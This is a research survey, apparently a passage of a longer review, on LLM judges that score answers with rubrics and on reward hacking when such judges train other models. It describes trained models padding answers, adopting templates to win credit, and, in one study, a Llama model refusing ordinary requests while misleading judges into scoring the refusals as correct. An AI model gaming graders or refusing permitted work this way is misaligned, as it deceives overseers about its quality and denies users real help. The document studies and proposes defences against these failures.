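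Two influential reward models write criteria and judge the answers in a single output. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, which reads the request and the answers, writes criteria called "principles", critiques the answers and scores each from 1 to 10. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model that solves a math or coding problem itself before judging the answers. For a chat request, the model writes criteria with percentage weights, justifies them, compares the answers and picks one. It doesn't have to calculate a weighted total.

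During reinforcement learning, both models receive a reward of +1 if their verdict matches the known preference and −1 if it does not. They get no reward for following their own criteria, so a model that wrote sensible criteria, ignored them and picked the right answer would still get full reward.

Their earlier training also included reasons written for a known verdict. For RM-R1, stronger models such as OpenAI's o3 received the preferred answer and wrote a justification for it, which RM-R1 then learned to imitate. The DeepSeek researchers gave the correct choice as a hint in some training examples and noticed shortcuts in some of the resulting critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

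Chen and colleagues say that RM-R1 faithfully follows its criteria, but they support this with case studies. In one, a user asks about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. RM-R1 gives accuracy a weight of 40 percent and rejects an answer partly for listing vision loss, which it labels atypical, although the disease can damage eyesight. The evaluation follows the stated priorities, but a judge that preferred the other answer for its fuller explanations could have written the same evaluation.

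### Accuracy with no criteria, self-written criteria and human criteria

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared judges on 1,147 pairs of answers. They chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Human experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. Each judge worked with no criteria, with criteria it had written from the request, and with the human criteria. Random guessing would pick the better answer half the time.

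| Judge | No criteria | Self-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Self-written criteria helped every judge, but most gained less than 5 points. Human-written criteria added another 22 to 28 points. The judges could evidently apply good criteria but had trouble writing them. Across five methods of generating criteria, the models' lists covered only 26 to 54 percent of the human experts' criteria, and more than half of the models' criteria matched nothing on the experts' lists.

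For example, one user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written criteria required an answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's criteria were about the arithmetic instead, so the judge rejected the answer that asked for the rate and accepted one that had assumed 3 percent.

The results with human criteria are also good evidence that criteria can change verdicts. On safety questions, Gemini-3-Flash chose the right answer 25.3 percent of the time with its own criteria and 91.3 percent with the human ones, so at least 66 percent of its safety verdicts must have changed. The judge and the answers were the same, and the judge used a list of criteria both times, so the content of the list must have made the difference.

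### Why a gain in accuracy proves little

Writing criteria could improve a verdict even if the judge never applied them. An LLM does more computation when it writes more text before its verdict, and that text can draw its attention to details of the task. For example, if a user asks for a function that uses no external libraries, a judge that repeats this constraint as a criterion may be more likely to notice a forbidden import. Summarizing the request might work equally well.

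In the *RubricBench* comparison, the judges with no criteria also gave their verdicts without any written reasoning, so their disadvantage could come from lacking either the criteria or the reasoning. Sun and colleagues tested five judges on the same benchmark, but told the judges with no criteria to reason thoroughly before giving a verdict. Average accuracy was 57.4 percent without criteria and 57.3 percent with self-written ones. GPT-4o-mini scored 51.8 percent with its own criteria and 56.1 percent without them, which is also much higher than the 46.7 percent it reached with its own criteria in the original study.

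So the gains in the table above may come more from reasoning than from criteria. But the two studies used different prompts, and Sun's also warned the judges with no criteria not to be swayed by length. That warning would help considerably on a benchmark with many long, wrong answers. The average also covers large differences between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 7.9 points from its own criteria, while a large Qwen3.5 model lost 6.1.

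RM-R1's results also suggest that the criteria contribute little. Reinforcement learning alone raised the underlying model's accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, from 85.8 to 89.5 percent. Also instructing it to write criteria or solve the problem first raised accuracy to 90.1 percent. A related model became more accurate as the researchers raised its reasoning limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens.

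However, extra computation cannot be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that sampling 32 sets of criteria instead of 4 lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy slightly, from 48.0 to 46.8 percent, so extra text apparently helps only if it contains something useful.

Writing its own criteria can make a judge perform worse. On three general benchmarks, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0 percent without criteria and 78.5 percent with its own. This drop is better evidence that the criteria constrained the verdicts than a small gain would be, because a judge that first settled on a verdict and then wrote criteria only to justify it should have stayed near 87 percent. Sun and colleagues think the generic criteria overrode the judge's sound overall impression, though the longer and more rigid procedure may also have caused some of the mistakes.

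### Tests that isolate the criteria

To learn whether a judge uses its criteria, an experimenter can interrupt it after it has written them, change the list, and let it continue. The predictions depend on why writing criteria helped:

| Change | If the judge uses the criteria | If writing only adds computation |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the list with neutral text of the same length | The benefit disappears | The benefit remains |
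| Swap in criteria from another task | Many verdicts change | Few verdicts change |
| Reverse the criterion that decided the case | The verdict changes | The verdict stays the same |
| Give the list to a different model | Its verdicts move toward the first judge's | Its verdicts move in no particular direction |

Reversing a criterion is the cleanest change because the list's length and subject stay almost the same. Deleting the list is less informative because it removes both the criteria and the extra computation. Swapping in a list on another subject might confuse the judge, for example if the list is about poetry and the judge is evaluating code.

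Few such tests have been published, and most meet only some of the table's requirements. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) come closest to a deletion test in *C2*. They trained two small judges to reason before choosing an answer, then measured the probability each gave to the correct choice with and without a self-written list of criteria. For most pairs of answers, the probability barely changed.

Either the judges ignored their criteria or the criteria were too bland to matter. To find out which, Kawabata and Sugawara sampled five lists for each pair and had GPT-5 rate them. On 300 pairs with at least one good and one bad list, the judges' accuracy was:

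| List given to the judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

The judges clearly responded to the lists. Replacing good lists with bad ones must have changed at least 19 percent of Tulu3's verdicts and at least 25 percent of Qwen3's. Extra computation cannot easily explain this, because bad lists also gave the judges more text to process but made both less accurate than they were with no list.

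GPT-5 rated the lists partly by how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, so these figures don't show how much a judge could gain in practice. This matters less for whether criteria influence verdicts, since the lists moved the judges in opposite directions on the same pairs. A bigger concern is that each list came with reasoning. If that reasoning suggested which answer was better, it could have influenced the judge independently of the criteria.

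Kawabata and Sugawara then trained judges to decide whether a list of criteria was helpful or misleading, and to judge without it if it seemed misleading. This made them more accurate. Averaged over four benchmarks, the Qwen3 judge reached 78.5 percent accuracy, compared with 75.6 percent for a judge that used its self-written lists every time. But a judge that can reject its criteria is less constrained by them. It could reject a list because the criteria are bad or because they support a verdict it wouldn't otherwise give.

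Results from other deletion tests are mixed. When the DeepSeek researchers removed principle writing from DeepSeek-GRM, its average accuracy fell from 69.9 to 67.5 percent. This is consistent with the principles mattering, but the model also lost the computation that went into writing them. In the CDRRM study, Liu and colleagues randomly deleted one to three criteria from each example in an existing training set and retrained the judge. Accuracy never fell by more than 0.42 points from 95.65. They conclude that many criteria were redundant, which is plausible because most lists had at least seven. However, a judge that ignored the criteria would have produced the same result.

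Deleting human-written criteria had a much larger effect. Gemini-3-Flash judged 75.4 percent of the *RubricBench* pairs correctly with two randomly chosen criteria per request, compared with 85.3 percent with up to eight. The difference from CDRRM may partly reflect the quality of the lists, since removing a criterion matters more when the remaining ones do not overlap with it.

### Borrowed and swapped criteria

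Several researchers have given one model's criteria to another. On the harder chat questions in RewardBench, GPT-4o was right 76.1 percent of the time with no principles, 75.9 percent with its own and 78.1 percent with DeepSeek-GRM's. On a test of instruction following, the figures were 56.0, 55.6 and 58.3 percent. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the principles transfer between models. The gains are small, but they probably come from the content of DeepSeek-GRM's principles rather than from the extra text, since GPT-4o's own principles also added text and did not help.

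*Rubrics Carry the Standard* provides stronger evidence. Claude Opus wrote twelve checks for each simulated cloud system. When Opus and two smaller Claude models applied those checks, all three rejected nearly every correct report, but they accepted nearly all of them when using handwritten checks. The verdicts therefore depended much more on the checks than on the model applying them.

When one model's criteria improve another model's judgments, the result is harder to interpret if the model that wrote the criteria had read the answers. In the C2 study, criteria from the larger Qwen3-32B raised the Tulu3 judge's average accuracy from 55.0 to 70.4 percent. The method's rubric generator reads both answers, so the larger model could have identified the better one and written criteria that favored it. For example, a rule against unfinished sentences would lead almost any judge to reject a truncated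 summary. The gain in accuracy shows that the criteria contain information about the verdict, but not that they produced the larger model's own preference.

No published study seems to have swapped in another task's criteria to see whether the benefit remains. The main method in *Support Vector Rubrics* is a rough substitute for that test. It collects 1,024 criteria from past preference pairs and uses the wording of a new request to select six. A formula then combines the judge's findings on each criterion. With this method, GPT-OSS-120B reached 82.8 percent on *RubricBench*, close to its 83.1 percent with human criteria.

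Almost half of the benchmark's pairs concern code or science, yet criteria specific to those subjects account for only 34 of the roughly 45,700 selections that Sun and colleagues report. These counts should be treated with some caution, because the selections add up to far more than six per pair. The judge was right on more than 82 percent of the pairs in each subject, so it can apparently judge coding questions well without criteria about code. However, general criteria such as accuracy and conciseness also apply to code, so the mismatch is much milder than if the judge had been given criteria about poetry.

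The formula also guarantees that the findings and weights affect the verdict. When Sun and colleagues gave all six criteria equal weight, accuracy dropped to 64.3 percent. If a judge writes weights but doesn't calculate the winner from them, as with RM-R1, the weights might not affect the verdict.

### Tampering with the reasoning

Similar tests exist for the reasoning that models write before answering a question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it or replaced it with meaningless filler, then checked whether the answer changed. Answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. Filler did not reproduce the benefit of real reasoning, which suggests that the benefit does not come from extra computation alone.

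More recent models may benefit more from filler tokens. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) decodes a model's hidden computation while it processes these tokens. In one test, the model had to add two numbers. Those two numbers were the top-ranked numbers in the decoded list in 35 percent of cases for DeepSeek V3 and 74 percent for Kimi K2. A judge might similarly compare two answers internally while it writes a generic list of criteria. Replacing the list with filler would then leave the verdict unchanged, even though the judge had compared the answers while writing the list.

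*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) contains perhaps the most informative experiment of this kind on an AI judge. The judge reasons in a sequence of numerical vectors instead of words. The researchers edited a single criterion to favor a chosen answer and measured the effect on 398 pairs. The judge's preference shifted toward that answer by an average of 4.58 in log-odds, enough to raise the probability of preferring it from 50 percent to about 99 percent.

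They then put the original rubric back in the prompt and inserted the reasoning the judge had produced under the edited one. The preference still shifted by 2.75, enough to move it from 50 percent to about 94 percent. About 60 percent of the effect remained without the edited criterion in the prompt, and it grew as they inserted more of the reasoning.

So in this judge, the criterion affected the reasoning and the reasoning affected the verdict. But the transplanted reasoning might contain the result of applying the criterion, or little more than a preference for one answer. The researchers supplied the rubric, and a judge might treat criteria it wrote itself differently, especially if it wrote them after reading the answers. The result also may not hold for every model, since a small judge mostly kept its verdict in the reversal test by Bagaria and colleagues.

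For self-written criteria, the equivalent experiment would keep the same criteria and change one of the judge's findings, such as from "answer B meets this requirement" to "answer B fails it". No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, but some verdicts would probably stay the same. In one *RubricBench* case, the human-written criteria required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge wrote that answer B failed this requirement but chose B anyway because it explained the problem better.

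## Evidence from training AI models on rubric-based verdicts

During training, a model changes in response to the judge's verdicts, so it can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In most of the experiments so far, the verdicts had no effect on the work being judged.

### From a rubric to a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on medical and science questions, using rubrics that larger models wrote. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric has two essential criteria, using the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. An important criterion is explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, and an optional one is interpreting the patient's base deficit.

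An LLM judge marks each criterion as met (s = 1) or not met (s = 0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

R = (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If the rubric had only these four criteria, an answer that left out the explanation would score 2.3 out of 3.0, or 0.77.

The model writes 16 answers to each question. The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

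Gunjal and colleagues also tried a holistic version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This judge could still score by general impression.

### How a small bonus grows

Suppose a judge applies its rubric correctly but also gives a little credit for confident padding. The reward is

R = q + 0.02p,

where q is the weighted share of criteria that the answer really meets and p is the number of padding paragraphs.

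This judge would look excellent on a fixed set of answers. If q and p are unrelated and have standard deviations of 0.2 and 1, respectively, the reward has a correlation of 0.995 with q.

Now suppose the model in training writes four answers that meet the same criteria but contain different amounts of padding:

| Answer | Criteria met (q) | Padding paragraphs | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
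| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.60 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.60 | 2 | 0.64 | +0.45 |
| D | 0.60 | 3 | 0.66 | +1.34 |

The bonus is tiny, but it is the only difference between these answers' rewards, so it determines all of the advantages. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages would be the same whether the bonus were 0.002 or 0.2 per paragraph.

If meeting another criterion added 0.10 to the reward, it would help as much as five paragraphs of padding. But training can only reinforce answers that the model writes. If the model meets this criterion in 1 of 100 attempts, only about 15 percent of groups of 16 answers will contain an example. Almost every group will contain answers of different lengths, so training has more chances to reinforce padding.

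Padding can eventually make answers worse. Suppose the answers grow by ten paragraphs, and the added text introduces an error that makes them fail a criterion worth 0.10. Then q falls from 0.60 to 0.50, but the reward rises from 0.60 to 0.70. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the model earns more reward without getting better at what the reward was supposed to measure. The correlation of 0.995 didn't reveal the problem because none of the fixed answers had this much padding.

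### Planted biases

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran a real version of this example. One judge scored answers against a rubric. A second judge checked for an irrelevant feature, and any answer that had it earned a bonus of 0.5. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. The bonus was large, since the researchers counted a rubric score above 0.5 as success.

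The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets with each of the four features. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. The researchers suspect that in the other two runs the feature was too rare in the model's answers for training to reinforce it. The model also learned to exploit features sooner when they tended to appear in successful answers early in training. Both observations fit the idea that training reinforces whatever rewarded behavior the model already produces by chance, although six runs is a small sample.

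Exploiting the bonus hurt the model's real performance. The model scored 47.4 on HealthBench after training on it without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. But on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers, some of the affected models lost little or nothing. Wang and colleagues think that judge may share the same preferences.

A judge can also reward length when no one has planted a length bonus. When *QUBRIC* (2026) swapped the training judge, a Claude Sonnet judge rewarded longer responses, and more of the trained model's answers hit the length limit.

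A model can raise its score by meeting the easier criteria, even when they are all genuine. In a small training run in *Autorubric* (2026), the model improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, and still failed some of the factual ones.

### Gains over plain overall scores

Rubric-based rewards can still work better than the alternative. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same model with several rewards and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations:

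| Basis of the judge's overall score | HealthBench result |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The rubric written without a reference answer added 8.1 points to the plain overall score, so the benefit did not come only from information about the right answer. In the main experiments, which used larger training sets, the relative gain over plain scores was up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

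GPT-4o-mini served as the judge in both training and evaluation, so some of the HealthBench gain could come from the model learning what that judge scores highly. This is much less of a concern for GPQA-Diamond because its questions have fixed answers.

The best results came from the holistic version, where nothing forced the judge to follow the rubric. The importance labels also seem to have added little, since in a separate comparison the model scored 37.2 percent with them and 38.8 percent without. The criteria evidently gave the judge useful information, but the results don't show that it combined them as the rubric specified.

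### Rising marks and falling quality

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies marked the same answers with the same rubrics but played no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. The share of new credits that were wrong was:

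| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

HealthBench scores followed a similar pattern. With the weak judge, the model's score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while with the strong judge it kept nearly all of its gain until the end.

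The figures may overstate the errors of the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on other answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as often as the panel's members did. Some of the credits that the panel rejected may therefore have been correct. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts less often, which supports the comparison between the two judges.

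About a third of the wrongly given credit went to answers that met only part of a compound criterion. In another third, the judge inferred something the answer never stated. In most of the rest, it accepted something related to the requirement but not the same. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

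In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same divergence when they tested models on questions from outside the training data. GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers every 20 steps. On medical questions, Claude's score for the trained model peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak. A fixed difference in strictness could not explain this pattern, because the two judges' scores would then rise and fall together.

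By then the model had settled on templates with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit. GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were almost all in the trained model's favor. At most 3.1 percent of the time, it rejected a criterion that Claude accepted. This imbalance is expected, since training reinforces mistakes that raise the reward and discourages those that lower it.

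This also limits a common argument for scoring criteria separately. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that independent errors average out over many criteria, but correlated or systematic errors do not. If a judge's error on each of ten equally weighted criteria has variance v, the variance of the average is 0.10v when the errors are independent and 0.55v when each pair correlates at 0.5. A halo effect would produce such correlations, and training makes this worse by favoring answers that push many errors in the same direction.

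### Worse answers under a strong judge

A model can also exploit the rubric itself. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel members using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8 percent of prompts, but without the rubrics they preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent. On a 7-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

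The rubrics are a likely explanation. About 90 percent of their weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6 percent was on criteria that reward avoiding something or check whether a claim is true. A model can satisfy such a rubric by adding material, and the average answer became 2.8 times as long. The criteria constrained the judge fairly well here, but they were incomplete.

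However, the judges without rubrics were effectively using a different rubric, one that was unusually tough on the trained model's faults. Their prompt asked them to rate conciseness, relevance and three other qualities, and told them to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. The faults are real, but a different prompt might have produced a smaller reversal than 85.8 to 78.4.

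### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a judge that reasons before scoring is better for training other models. They trained small Qwen3 models to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others also learned to imitate the larger model's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. They then used each judge to train other models and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

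Every model trained with a non-reasoning judge showed severe reward hacking. Its scores from the training judge approached the maximum while its scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the reward hacking.

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on fixed answers did not predict these results. Agreement was 0.878 for a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, slightly higher than the 0.859 for a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Yet models trained with the smaller judge later earned very high scores from gpt-oss-120b.

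Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 0.878 to 0.897, but models trained with this judge still learned to hack the reward. This is fairly direct evidence that a rubric can improve a judge on fixed answers without making it safe to use for training.

The reasoning judges' success was also partly illusory. The researchers read the answers of a Llama model trained with one of these judges and found that it declined ordinary requests and misled the judge into scoring the refusals as correct. The trick worked on gpt-oss-120b and also on a benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, where the model beat a baseline system about 90 percent of the time in creative writing. Changing gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the trick did not stop it.

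One reason may be that gpt-oss-120b was not fully independent of the training judges, which had learned from its scores and reasoning and so may share its weaknesses. But GPT-4.1 was also fooled, and the judges had not learned from it.

### Checking single criteria in long agent tasks

Training with the weighted formula requires a judge that can at least mark individual criteria correctly. This is hard when the work is a long research report or the record of an AI agent editing software. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark that measures how well judges mark criteria on such work. It contains 2,458 pairs of a criterion and a piece of work, each with a human label. The research reports average about 7,100 tokens and the coding records about 49,400.

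The main score is balanced accuracy averaged over types of criteria, where random guessing scores 50. The best judge for research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7, and the best for coding, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4. Both were close to the human annotators, who averaged 94.5 on research reports and 90.5 on coding. However, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B scored only 72.3 on coding, and developers often choose small judges for training because they are cheap.

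RuVerBench may overstate how reliable judges are in training. Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria, which people could not label consistently, and criteria that combined several independent conditions. Yet such compound criteria accounted for the largest share of wrong credits in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. The work in RuVerBench also came from models that had not trained against these judges, so it contained none of the tricks that models might learn from such training.

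Judges were much less accurate on coding when they checked several criteria in one call. With four or five criteria per call, all six judges tested did worse than with one, most by 15 to 35 points. For research reports, the changes ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. The individual coding figures are very noisy because this test used a fifth of the benchmark, which left only about 29 unmet coding criteria, and balanced accuracy gives those half the weight. For example, GPT-OSS-120B gained 6.6 points with three criteria per call and lost 15.4 with four. But all six judges would be unlikely to get worse by chance.

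Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote helps only on criteria the judge usually marks correctly. Three independent votes raise accuracy on a criterion from 70 to 78 percent, but lower it from 30 to 22 percent. In coding, GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong on about a fifth of the criteria, and using nine votes instead of one lowered its overall accuracy by 3.6 points.

### Inspectable rewards and borrowed authority

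Supporters of rubric-based rewards argue that these rewards are easier to inspect and correct than a single overall score. The evidence that they are easier to inspect is strong. Mahmoud and colleagues could trace wrongly given credit to particular criteria and count how much of the rubrics' weight rewarded adding material. They did this after training, but anyone could have seen the imbalance in the rubrics beforehand.

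There is also good evidence that correcting a rubric changes the verdicts on the same work. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Claude Opus revised its overly strict checks after seeing 36 security reports labeled pass or fail. The revised rubric treated advice on fixing the problems as optional and added a check for missed weaknesses.

Penalizing errors and padding is an obvious remedy for rubrics that reward only additions, but it is less clear whether this works in training. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria about common pitfalls, their model's score stayed at 37.2 percent. They suggest that the pitfalls, which an LLM generated, may have missed the mistakes that mattered. Mahmoud and colleagues recommend trying targeted penalties but did not test them.

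A skeptic would say that a rubric lends authority to a verdict the judge reached some other way. A developer who read only GPT-4o-mini's marks would have seen steady progress on specific medical criteria, with an explanation for each mark, even though the panel rejected most of the new credits. The problem would be worse with a judge like the one Bagaria and colleagues tested, which changed its verdict for at most a third of the criteria that were reversed. Training on such a judge's marks could teach a model much the same behavior whether the judge used a rubric or its opposite.

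This evidence shows that the marks can be badly misleading, but not that the judge settled on an overall verdict first. A judge that accepts half of a compound criterion may just be checking carelessly. Researchers could test whether wrongly awarded credits cluster in the same answers, even across unrelated criteria, as they would if the judge were marking from a general impression. They could also show the judge only the passage relevant to one criterion, so that it could not form an impression of the whole answer.

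### Safeguards

Judging one criterion per call should keep criteria from interfering with one another. The direct evidence that this helps comes from fixed data, and the benefit varies. It was large for RuVerBench's coding records, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that separate calls changed agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points. Gunjal and colleagues judged criteria separately in one training method, which performed worse than the holistic version. However, the two methods also combined scores differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate calls.

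Making a separate call for each criterion takes a lot of compute in training, where the judge may have to check thousands of answers. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reduces the compute needed by predicting which criteria will be most informative. Training with half the criteria gave results within 0.1 points of training with all of them.

Researchers have tested combining criterion scores in code during training. This stops the judge from ignoring the weights, but it cannot correct a wrong mark, and the choice of formula matters. Yang and colleagues tried a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the model's answers differ. The outside judge gave the resulting model 27.0 percent, compared with 28.2 percent when the weights were left unchanged. They suggest that the method concentrated training on the criteria that the model was learning to game.

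The paper's own method, Rubric Dropout, leaves a random 30 to 50 percent of each rubric out of the reward at every training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns no reward when that criterion is left out. With half the criteria dropped, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 57.4 percent on science questions late in training, compared with 50.4 percent without dropout. On medical questions the gain was about 2 points. The outside judge's scores still fell after their peak, by 16.4 points on science questions compared with 21.5 without dropout. Each setting had only one run.

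Random dropping should work less well when several criteria reward the same trick. If two criteria are near copies and each has a 50 percent chance of being left out, both are left out only 25 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues improved their results by dropping similar criteria together. But no version of dropping would remove the padding bonus in the worked example, because that bonus does not depend on any criterion.

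Rubric edits need auditing, but the audits have been tested mainly on fixed data. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Claude Opus reviewed a handwritten rubric without seeing any labels and added requirements that the task had never stated, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97 to 6 percent. The paper proposes accepting an edit only if it does no harm on labeled examples and preserves checks learned from earlier labels, which kept nine of ten revised rubrics within 5 points of their original quality. *PReMISE* (2026) audits the judge that a rubric produces and edits the rubric where the judge fails, while *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training begins.

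An audit before training can miss weaknesses in the judge that training later exposes. Developers could repeat the counterfactual rubric edits on the model's latest answers every few hundred steps, and stop training if the judge starts crediting both a criterion and its reverse. None of the training studies above reports doing this. *MetaRubric* (2026) comes closest. It tests whether a judge still credits a criterion after researchers remove the required evidence from the answer. Evidence locking made verdicts less sensitive to padding and confident tone, but this finding also comes only from fixed pairs of summaries.

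Checking with a separate judge revealed the decline in both Mahmoud's and Yang's training experiments. The check works only if the second judge has different weaknesses from the first, and the Llama model fooled two outside judges. On RuVerBench, the errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 16 to 21 percent on average, so judges from different companies may often catch each other's mistakes. But those were ordinary errors, and a model in training may find one that the judges share.

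The reward can also combine scores from several judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), by Liu, Harrington and colleagues, training on a plain average of the judges' scores worked no better than training on the best single judge's scores. Giving confident judges more weight and leaving out answers on which the judges disagreed worked better than using any single judge.

Developers can detect some warning signs of hacking without a second judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely the model was to write the same answers without it. This gap shrinks as the model learns what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that searches training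 logs for new habits in high-scoring answers. In the six runs with planted biases, the agent dated the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average, although real biases may be harder to recognize.

Researchers have so far used human spot checks mostly to validate judges on fixed answers. The experts in Mahmoud's study marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject, but the answers came from older models, not from the ones that had learned to exploit the judge. Checks during training would be more useful if they concentrated on newly credited criteria. If the share of wrong credits rose from 39 to 65 percent, as it did with the weak judge, an expert who checked 50 new credits early in training and 50 near the end would probably notice the increase.

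People who do these checks also need to report errors on good and bad work separately, because base rates can inflate accuracy. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Opus's first draft failed nearly every correct report, but it would still be 89 percent accurate on a test set where 90 percent of the reports were flawed.
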